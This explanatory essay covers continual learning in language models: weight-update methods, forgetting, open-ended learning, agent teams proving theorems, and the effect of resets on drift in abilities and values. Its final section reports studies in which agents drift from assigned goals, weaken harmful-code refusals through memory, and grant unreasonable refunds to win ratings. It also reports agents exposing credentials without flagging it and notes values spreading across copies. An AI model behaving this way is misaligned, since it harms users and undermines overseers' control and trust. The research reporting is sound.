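
### Writing to the weights

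Changing a model's weights makes new knowledge available in every later context, without the need to find or load it. But simply training the model on a new text teaches it surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on single passages from an encyclopedia, then asked it questions about them without showing the text. Its accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The model had practised continuing the passage, not answering differently worded questions about its facts.

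In a method called SEAL, a model writes its own study material, much as a student rewrites lecture notes. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it. A separate copy of the model trains on each list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model then learns to write lists like the one that led to the best answers.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
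|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After learning what kind of notes helped it most, the small model learned slightly more from its own notes than from notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, even though the passages were chosen because it could understand them fully when they were in its context, so much of the context gap evidently remained. Testing each list of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which adds up quickly over many lists and passages.

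Training can also succeed where the context alone fails. A Llama model with a billion weights solved none of eight simple ARC puzzles from the examples in its context. With a method called SEAL, the model chose how to vary the examples and train on them, and 72.5% of its attempts were correct. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that this kind of training could solve, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method works on ARC puzzles in general.

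*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that context distillation can make a model less likely to express uncertainty when it learns to imitate a copy of itself that was given the solution. In mathematics, models trained this way improved quickly on familiar problems but did up to 40% worse on unfamiliar kinds.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that learns continually needs many updates, and each can overwrite the results of earlier ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, though researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. The cause is the same as in the earlier example of the robins and penguins.

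When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. Wang and colleagues used a longer sequence of 100 passages to compare SEAL's procedure with their own method, SCoL. In SCoL, the model reads each passage and selects up to ten of its 28 layers to update. Training rewards the model for answering questions about the new passage and penalises it for getting worse on earlier ones.

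| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, applied in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

After 100 updates, every version scored lower on the passages than the original model, which had never seen them. SCoL caused far less forgetting than SEAL's procedure, but updating the last ten layers each time protected earlier learning almost as well as SCoL did. Choosing which layers to update mainly helped the model learn the new passage.

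Another approach is to test each change before keeping it. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much forgetting an update would cause, and rejects the update or scales it down if the forgetting is too great.

### The Sleep method and the two-language experiment

Behrouz and colleagues built their Sleep method on Hope, an architecture from *Nested Learning*. An ordinary transformer has feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in pretraining. Hope has a chain of these blocks that keep changing after training, each at a different rate. One might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. If a faster block loses information, a slower one may still hold it.

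This only postpones forgetting, because the slower blocks eventually change too. Sleep therefore adds a consolidation stage before a fast block updates:

1. Calculate the fast block's new weights without applying them yet.
2. Add a small set of new weights to the next slower block. Train only these, on text the model generates itself, until the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
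3. Apply the update, and clear any extra weights that earlier sleep stages had added to the fast block.

A second phase, called dreaming, resembles SEAL. The model writes practice material, trains on the most promising pieces, and learns to write more of the kind that improves its performance.

To test whether this prevents forgetting, the researchers used a task with Manchu and Kalamang that Behrouz and colleagues had introduced in *Nested Learning*. A model receives learning materials for the languages in its context and translates phrases into English. In one condition, it learns a single language and is tested on it. In the other, it learns both, one after the other, and is then tested on each. The researchers compared ordinary in-context learning with versions of Hope that had one, two or three consolidation stages. They left out dreaming so that any benefit would come from consolidation.

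With a single language, every version of Hope did at least as well as ordinary in-context learning. When two languages were learned in sequence, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its improvement over translating without any materials. Hope kept much more of its improvement, and each added stage helped. With three stages, it scored nearly as high as when it learned each language alone. Cartridges and ordinary fine-tuning each did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

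This is good evidence that consolidation can protect what a model has learned when it learns something new. It does not show that consolidation is better than notes, because none of the systems could save the Kalamang materials and look them up when given a Kalamang phrase. A sequence of two languages is also very short. Pei and colleagues also concluded from their cipher test that language models have some prior knowledge of Manchu, although the researchers in this study treat both languages as new to the models.

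Dreaming mattered more in a test on encyclopedia passages like those used for SEAL. On single passages, the full Sleep method scored 48.9%, Sleep without dreaming scored 35.7%, and SEAL scored 46.7%. Writing good practice material seems to account for most of the gain in learning facts.

### Fifty facts in sequence

Cortex, a method from Zhang and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. While the material is in its context, the model writes questions that someone might ask later and answers them. A copy without the material then learns to match the answers' probabilities and the original model's internal activations at every layer. Training changes only a small set of new weights in the feed-forward blocks, which either adjust the existing connections or form new channels alongside them, depending on the version.

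To limit forgetting, Cortex keeps the questions from earlier updates but not the original material. Before each new update, the current model answers the old questions again, and Cortex trains it on a mix of these answers and the new ones. This is a simple counterpart of replay in the brain.

Zhang and colleagues taught a 14-billion-weight Qwen model 50 facts, one at a time. Afterwards, the version with new channels, which added 740,000 weights per fact, had kept 88.9% of the context gap and 99.8% of its other performance. The version that adjusted existing connections had kept 80.6% and 97.2%. ROME, the best older method for editing facts, had a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

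With replay, both versions correctly answered more than 96% of direct questions about a fact after 25 later updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for the version with new channels and 8.0% for the other. This happened even though the weights added for earlier facts had not changed, because later updates altered the signals that reached them.

The model was also much better at repeating a fact than at using it. It answered 95.3% of direct questions correctly, but only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference. For example, after an update about a museum moving from Lyon to Turin, it would probably name the right city but would be less likely to name the right country. Most of this weakness was there from the start, since the model scored only 52.4% on the inference questions just after each update. These scores also imply that the original model made some mistakes even with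 the facts in its context, because otherwise the overall consolidation rate could not have reached 88.9%.

Results for skills were more uneven. Zhang and colleagues gave models the documentation for 15 programming packages too recent to be in their training data. After learning all 15 together, a Qwen model closed 66% to 74% of the gap and kept at least 98% of its performance on other tasks. GPT-OSS-20B closed over 90% of the gap when it learned one package at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it learned them together.

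On household tasks, the version of Cortex that adjusted existing connections kept all of GPT-OSS-20B's gain but only 23% of its performance on other tests, while the version with new channels kept 95%. On the customer-service tasks, the first version lowered the model's score to 56.3%, below where it started, even though the notes themselves had raised it to 64.7%. A method that works well for facts can therefore fail badly on a skill, so developers would have to test for damage after each kind of update.

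The amounts of material were also small. The 50 facts total about 800 tokens, and the documentation for the 15 packages totals about 5,000. A grammar book is far longer, and nobody has shown that Cortex could absorb one.

### What deployed products do

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed, unable to acquire lasting abilities from use. Products compensate mainly with text. Since 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user for later conversations. OpenAI's products also use compaction, one of the settings that raised the company's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

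Some products do update weights from use. In September 2025, the maker of the coding tool Cursor reported that it was training its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions, and releasing new versions throughout the day. This training adjusts one shared model based on the behaviour of many people, so it does not let the model remember what one programmer explained to it that morning.

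Personal updates would be harder to run because a company would need separate added weights for each user, a way to check each update for harm, and rules about which private information the weights may hold. Zhang and colleagues imagine two linked loops, in which individual copies learn from their own users and pass general lessons back to a shared model. They compare this to how individual learning feeds into culture, a link that Pope thought most animals lack.

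### Whether models still lack consolidation

SEAL, Sleep and Cortex each now give language models a way to transfer what they learn in context into their weights. A plain context window still provides no way to do this and, according to Google, most deployed models still lack one.

Saved text is a less clear case. A model with good notes can behave as if it remembers, and for an address or a project plan that may be all a user needs. But it has to find the note and work out its implications each time, like a patient with amnesia who keeps a diary. In children, consolidation also changes how they handle related material, as when learning "biscal" slowed their response to "biscuit". The closest test for models is whether they can draw inferences from what they have learned, and even Cortex did this correctly only about half the time.

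The other large difference is the number of updates. The longest sequences in these experiments had 50 facts or 100 passages, and by the end the model that learned 100 passages had forgotten much of what it learned. A ten-year-old has slept about 3,650 nights, and what the child learned before most of those nights still helps the child learn new things.

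## Whether learning in context can continue without limit

Learning to count lets a child learn to add, and addition leads to multiplication, fractions and algebra. A language model can also build on what it learned earlier, for as long as its context lasts or its notes are kept. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of learning has a limit while the weights stay fixed.

### A definition of open-endedness

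Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of things, such as aircraft designs. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts a later one, number T, with an expected error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

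- Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. For every t and every T after it, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes later items easier to predict. If t′ comes after t but before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the overall pattern of the noise. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the picture stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

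For a childhood, the observer could be a grandmother who visits every month, and the series could be what the child can do at each visit. She could use visits from the child's second year to predict the child's abilities at two and a half fairly well, but her predictions for age nine would be very poor. Visits up to the age of eight would help her a good deal in predicting the child's abilities at nine. Childhood therefore roughly fits the definition, at least for some years. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some time horizon. They put the horizon of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described earlier, at about a month of training, after which its range of tasks and the size of its network limited further learning.

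Forgetting can end open-endedness even when there is plenty left to learn. In an example from the same paper, someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. Once the reader's memory is full, they start to forget old articles, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. A model has the same problem when early lessons drop out of its context.

The definition covers only what a system produces. It leaves out whether learners choose their own goals, as children often do in play, and does not require learners' concepts to change.

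### How children build the concept of number

Susan Carey, who ran the "chromium" study with Elsa Bartlett, argues that children acquire some concepts they previously had no way to express. Her main example in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts* (2004) is the whole numbers.

Infants start with two ways of representing quantity, neither of which can represent exactly 15. One is approximate. At seven months, infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The other tracks individual objects, up to three. If infants aged 10 to 14 months see three objects go into a box, they reach in for exactly three, but if they see four go in and get one back, they don't keep searching for the rest.

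Children then take about a year and a half to get from reciting the number words to understanding them:

1. Early in their third year, they can recite the list and touch objects one by one as they do so.
2. They learn what "one" means. Asked for one penny, they hand over one. Asked for two or for five, they grab a handful, and the handful for five is no bigger.
3. Six to nine months later they learn "two", and some months after that "three".
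4. Some months later still, they work out how counting gives the number of things in any set.

The last step changes how children correct mistakes. Suppose a child who was asked for four objects hands over six, and the experimenter asks the child to count them and fix the set. Children who understand counting take some away, but those at the earlier stages almost always add more, even though they have just counted to six.

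According to *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero*, Carey proposes that children attach the first few number words to set sizes they can recognise at a glance, then infer that each further word means one more. The list of words meant almost nothing to them when they learned it, but it gave them an ordered set of symbols that they could later give meanings to. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey argues that the resulting system is more powerful than anything the child built it from, and that this kind of learning needs external symbols such as words or mathematical notation.

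The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that learning could do this. He argued that if people learn a concept by testing a hypothesis about it, they must already be able to express the hypothesis. Lance Rips and colleagues made a narrower objection in 2006. They argued that a child's experience with one, two and three fits a list that starts again after some number as well as it fits a list that never ends, so something the child already has must favour the endless one. Evidence also suggests that the insight is less sudden than Carey's account implies. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) found that many children who could count out a set correctly did not yet know that adding one object moves the count on by one word.

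If Carey is right, a learner limited to the concepts it started with would eventually fall behind a child. But the mechanism she proposes depends on written or spoken symbols, and a language model can produce those in its context as easily as a child can recite a list.

### Why fixed weights might set a ceiling

A context window can hold only a limited number of skills. If a model needs 2,000 tokens to record each skill, a million-token window holds 500 skills and nothing else. Notes stored outside the context remove this limit, but the model has to find the notes it needs and can combine only those it loads together.

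The way the model reads also stays the same. A chess player with years of practice sees at a glance what a beginner works out piece by piece. A model with fixed weights and extensive chess notes in its context has to apply the notes afresh in every game, with the same number of layers as before. Byrnes's doubts about in-context learning, described at the start, rest largely on this difference.

Mistakes can also build up. Suppose each note a model writes has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that nobody catches, and each note relies on the ones before. The chance that 1,000 notes are all correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 30,000 notes, it is less than one in a trillion. A child also makes mistakes but keeps discovering many of them by seeing what happens in the world, whereas a model that only rereads its notes has nothing else to check them against.

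### What a model can do by writing and rereading

A finite context window does not limit what a language model with fixed weights can compute, as long as the model has unlimited room to write. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a single prompt that led it to apply each of 2,027 simple rules correctly. To apply a rule, the model reads the first two symbols of a string, deletes the first, and adds something at the end. Together, the rules simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The model needs to see only the front of the string at any moment, so the string can be far longer than its window.

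This result has little bearing on learning in practice. An ordinary lookup table with 2,027 entries could apply the same rules, but it would not be expected to learn a language. Universality means that the model could run a learning program if it had one, but does not show that it would ever write one. The result also assumes that the model never makes an error. At a rate of one error per million steps, it would have more than a 50% chance of failing within about 700,000 steps, and simulating even a modest program this way takes a vast number of steps.

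Saving useful procedures is a more practical way around the ceiling. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* proposes that people, who can consider only a few options at a time, reach complex ideas by reusing concepts they have already worked out. For example, suppose a learner has ten basic operations, and a problem takes eight of them in a row. There are 100 million such sequences, too many to try. But if the solution is one four-step procedure done twice, the learner could first find that procedure on an easier problem with only 10,000 possible sequences and save it as an eleventh operation. The hard problem would then take two steps, with only 121 two-step sequences to try.

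Saved procedures make it possible to find the eight-step solution, but they don't extend what the learner could express in principle, since that solution was always available. Whether this counts as acquiring a new concept is much the same question that Carey and Fodor dispute.

Errors need a different remedy, a check from outside the model's own notes. Hughes and colleagues judged that language models were not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn the patterns in a fixed training set. However, they added that a model's context weakens this argument, because the model might recombine ideas there without end if some external measure established which combinations were valid. Computer programs and formal proofs both offer such a measure, and the longest runs so far have relied on one or the other.

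### Voyager's skill library

An early attempt at open-ended learning with fixed weights took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools that let them gather better materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play it in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to its current situation, under a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible.
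2. It writes a program to carry out the task, runs it, and revises it using error messages and reports from the game.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If so, the program goes into a library with a description.
4. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs, and GPT-4 can build them into the next one.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other methods tested. Without the library, its progress tended to level off later. The library made little difference to simple tools but more to advanced ones. Voyager took 11 rounds to reach stone tools with the library and 9 without it, but 21 rounds to reach iron tools with the library and 29 without it. It made diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and in none without it.

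Wang and colleagues then put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and gave it four tasks it had not done before. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed for each task over three attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

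Earlier learning clearly sped up later tasks, although each task was attempted only three times. The skills were stored more in the library than in the model. AutoGPT, another system built on GPT-4, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. But a library can't replace a capable model. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items.

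The order of tasks mattered even more. Choosing tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them cut the number of items found by 93%, since some tasks are impossible before others. Some of GPT-4's good choices came from what it had read about Minecraft in pretraining. Some of its bad ones may have too, such as a plan to make a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. Minecraft also has a finite list of items, so Voyager could not keep finding new ones forever.

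### Proofs by teams of agents

In August 2026, dozens of copies of an internal Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The run took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that people guided the models only with occasional remarks about priorities.

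Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps every statement in a shared graph, linked to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents can use it to see which statements are ready to prove and to search for existing results. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, explains that agents without the graph duplicated each other's work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* argues that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. If so, the limit the agents first reached came from how they organised their notes, and they could go well past it with the same weights.

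The company Cursor describes something similar in a test where teams of agents had to rebuild a database program from its documentation. Cursor's redesigned team passed 80% of the hidden tests in four hours, while its older team, with the same models and time limit, went so far off course that the company paused it within two hours.

The Fermat agents also dealt with accumulating errors. Lean rejected any invalid proof, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the last day. Before anyone tried to build on the lemma, a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

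OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result involved new mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether smooth motion could break down under them had been an open question for about 90 years. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later collected the most useful ideas from separate groups and passed them on. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages.

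OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so this was not purely learning in context. The source of some of the ideas is also disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on his own proof, has questioned how OpenAI reached its result so fast. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but considers it possible, though unlikely, that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

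### Whether the agents gained skills or accumulated results

A proved theorem is a result that any agent can cite without understanding the proof. A Voyager program is closer to a skill, because it works in worlds it was not written for. An agent could also get better at learning, so that each new subject takes less effort than the last. Children accumulate results, acquire skills and get better at learning, but the long runs provide clear evidence only of accumulated results.

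The Fermat agents sped up. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 29,500 by the end. That is roughly 2,000 a day between the second and sixth days and nearly 4,000 a day after that. But the later theorems may have been smaller or easier to work on in parallel, and the agents had more finished results to draw on, so the rate would probably have risen even if no agent had become better at mathematics.

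Earlier results could be very useful in later work. On the tenth day, an agent took over a problem that the team had estimated would take weeks, and finished it in two hours and 16 minutes. It attributed this mostly to a proof it had written earlier that week, which already contained the hard part "in disguise". Recognising this took skill, but the record doesn't show whether the agent could have done so on the first day. The estimate may also have been too high. On the fifth day, the team had allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

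A repeat of the project was much faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project and producing a proof one-seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me, using ordinary programming tools and a shared database. However, they ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of 59 intermediate goals. The improvement could have come from the model, the lemmas, the list or the larger team.

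The Fermat project did not require new concepts either. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, wrote on his blog that the proof follows the early literature and "adds nothing" to the mathematics, The Next Web reports. The Navier–Stokes work is a better candidate for open-ended learning, but its agents had a fixed target and stopped when they reached it. Open-ended learners would have gone on to choose further problems and become able to solve ones that had been out of reach.

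### Positions on continual learning

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think fixed weights are a basic mistake. They started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton sees no need for a special term for continual learning, because he thinks all learning is continual.

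The hypothesis is a good reason to keep learning, but a weaker reason to do it in the weights, since a model can also keep up with a changing world by taking notes. Repeatedly changing the weights can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence. In one set-up, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. A method called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, largely prevented this decline. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method, but that is a separate problem, in which a network loses skills it has already learned.

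Andrej Karpathy, a former research leader at OpenAI and Tesla, also thinks models lack continual learning. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a person builds up a context during the day and that sleep seems to distil it into the brain, while a model starts each conversation from nothing. He expected this and other gaps to take about a decade to close. He made that estimate before the long runs of 2026, so it may have changed.

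Patel's own reason is that some skills are hard to put into words. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away after the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. He argued that no student would learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they became. In December 2025, he predicted that AI companies would make progress on continual learning within a year, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

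Amodei is the most optimistic about fixed weights. In the February 2026 interview quoted earlier, he told Patel that continual learning might not be a barrier. His reasons were that broad training already generalises widely, that a million tokens corresponds to days or weeks of human reading, and that longer contexts are mainly an engineering problem. He pointed to programming, where the code supplies much of what a new employee would have to learn on the job. He also thought Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

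The Fermat run supports Amodei's view for work that agents can write down and check. It does little to answer Patel, because one agent can pass a complete lemma to another but can't fully pass on a feel for the saxophone.

### A test of whether learning speeds up

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys more than 300 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. The monkeys learned slowly on the early problems. By the end, they chose correctly about 97% of the time on their second try at a new pair, because they had learned to stay with an object that had hidden food and switch from one that hadn't.

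For language models, researchers could invent ten skills that appear nowhere in the training data and teach them in random order. The key measure would be

speed-up = attempts needed when a skill comes first / attempts needed when it comes tenth

If a model needs 40 attempts to master a skill at the start and 25 after learning nine others, the speed-up is a factor of 1.6. Voyager's results give a speed-up of about 1.6 on its four new tasks, but this comes from a single comparison, and GPT-4's pretraining had partly covered the skills involved.

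The researchers would have to keep the model and harness unchanged throughout, unlike in the repeat of the Fermat proof or the Navier–Stokes run. One group of models would keep their full notes, another only the finished answers, and a third equally long notes on unrelated subjects. If only the first group sped up, the models would have learned something about how to learn. If the second group did as well as the first, accumulated results would be enough to explain the gain. Some of the skills should be easy to describe and others hard, such as controlling an unfamiliar simulated vehicle, because if Patel's argument is right, the speed-up would occur mainly in skills that are easy to describe.

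The test would also need to run much longer than ten skills. Monkeys and children get better at learning any one kind of problem and then level off, and a model might improve for ten skills but level off at 50 as its notes became harder to search. Sutton and Javed's position implies that a model with fixed weights would level off well before one that keeps updating them. Running both kinds of model through 1,000 skills would test this, provided the model that updates its weights avoided the decline that Dohare and colleagues found.

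## Whether starting afresh limits drift in abilities and values

A model that loses what it learned at the end of each episode is less useful than one that keeps it, but it may also be easier to trust. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged.
2. Every episode begins from the same state, which the developer tested before release.
3. Nothing carries over from one episode to the next.

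If all three hold, any change in the model's abilities or values during an episode ends with that episode. Tests from before release stay informative because every conversation starts with the same model the developer tested.

Unlike a model that starts each conversation afresh, a person can't be returned to an earlier state. Someone who joins a company at 25 may be more skilled and more cynical at 45. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says the right comparison for an AI system that keeps learning is how a person's goals change over decades, not while answering one question.

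Resets stop the effects of a bad episode from lasting, though they don't make one less likely. Suppose one episode in 500 gives an AI agent a bad habit. If the agent starts afresh each time, the rate of bad episodes stays at one in 500, however long it is in use. If the habit persists, the chance that the agent has it is 63% after 500 episodes and 95% after 1,500. A reset also restores any faults the model had at release.

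Tests can become less informative even when all three premises hold, because the work may change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, dating from the period before its collapse. Unsafe responses accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory. The researchers attribute this shared trend to the messages, which became more numerous and more sensitive.

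### Where the premises fail

Deployed systems depart from the premises in several ways.

| Source of change | What could drift | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A long episode | How closely the model keeps to its assigned goal | Within one run |
| Notes and memory files | Working methods, habits and the way the model applies its values | Over weeks, or after one incident |
| A memory that many copies share | The same, in every copy that reads it | As soon as the other copies read it |
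| Logs of use that enter later training | Abilities and values in the weights | With each new version |
| Changes to the weights during use | Abilities and values in the weights | With each update |

A developer that trains a new version on logs can test it before release and so start again from a known point. But there is little time for testing if new versions come out throughout the day, as Cursor's did in 2025. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers can choose ordinary training tasks with good behaviour in mind, while learning on the job reinforces whatever behaviour the job rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and a model might change in a similar way.

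If copies of an AI system share a memory, a change in one copy could spread to many. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) warns that an AI system could start out with acceptable values and lose them through updates to its long-term memory. Values that favour long-term influence might spread most easily, because a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

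### Drift within one long run

Some episodes now last for days, which leaves a lot of time for an agent to change before any reset. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In some runs, the agent also received news articles and emails that favoured profit, though none told it to change its goal.

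The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs. When they reversed the two goals and simply told the agents to maximise profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted the most. Firmer instructions greatly reduced drift in all four models.

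In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. They drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

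The agents seem to have drifted by imitating their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past actions with random text, drift increased with the number of random examples, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A record of past actions is also a set of examples, so the ability that lets a model learn a task from its context may also make it continue an old pattern.

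Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in several models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had these models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Drift can therefore continue after a new model takes over if it inherits the old record.

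Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, so correcting an agent's instructions may not be enough without also clearing its history.

Both studies tested goals given in a prompt, in an artificial setting, so they are weak evidence about values a model acquired in training. They do show that a model's behaviour can change a good deal while its weights stay fixed.

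Compaction can also change an agent's behaviour during a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes research in which compaction removed safety rules the agent had received at the start. A summary that keeps only what the task seems to need can easily omit a rule that has not yet been relevant. A harness could guard against this by restoring the original rules after each summary.

### Agents that keep notes

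Al-Tawaha and colleagues simulated assistants in a medical practice and a university registrar's office to separate the effects of memory from those of changing work. Each scenario had about 4,000 harmless interactions. After every 200, the researchers froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 test requests with and without it. They attributed a failure to the memory only if the assistant failed with it, succeeded without it, and used unsafe content that came from the stored material.

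When memory systems searched widely through old material, these failures became more common as the history grew, reaching about 30% to 50% of test requests. They often stayed at 10% to 20% with a system that favoured recent material. These rates overstate the ordinary risk because the researchers had picked requests that caused failures in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the main cause was the amount of stored material.

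Many of the failures involved accurate notes being used where they didn't belong. For example, a question from one diabetic patient could bring up another's records, which the assistant then used in its reply. Summaries caused other errors. In one case, the memory system combined severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range for European staff, and the assistant told a third employee to expect £20,000. These mistakes can be serious, but they do not show that the model's values on privacy or honesty have weakened.

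The same study tested agents that work on a developer's computer and write their own notes. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes to the agents' memories. This made the agents more likely to expose passwords or similar credentials while following one of their earlier notes. The likelihood rose in all seven combinations of model and software tested, with the smallest increase for Claude Opus 4.6. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

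Notes can weaken a model's refusals as well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent build up a memory of useful strategies over three rounds of ordinary software problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

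Such changes can be sudden. In one simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until about round 60 and then rapidly got worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single run, but it suggests that an agent could pass a monthly check and become less safe the next day.

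Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written memories of past jobs in which certain actions had earned good feedback. The models often repeated these actions even when doing so would harm the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models took these harmful actions in any of the 40 cases. This is good evidence for the reset argument, at least where the cause is in the memories rather than the weights.

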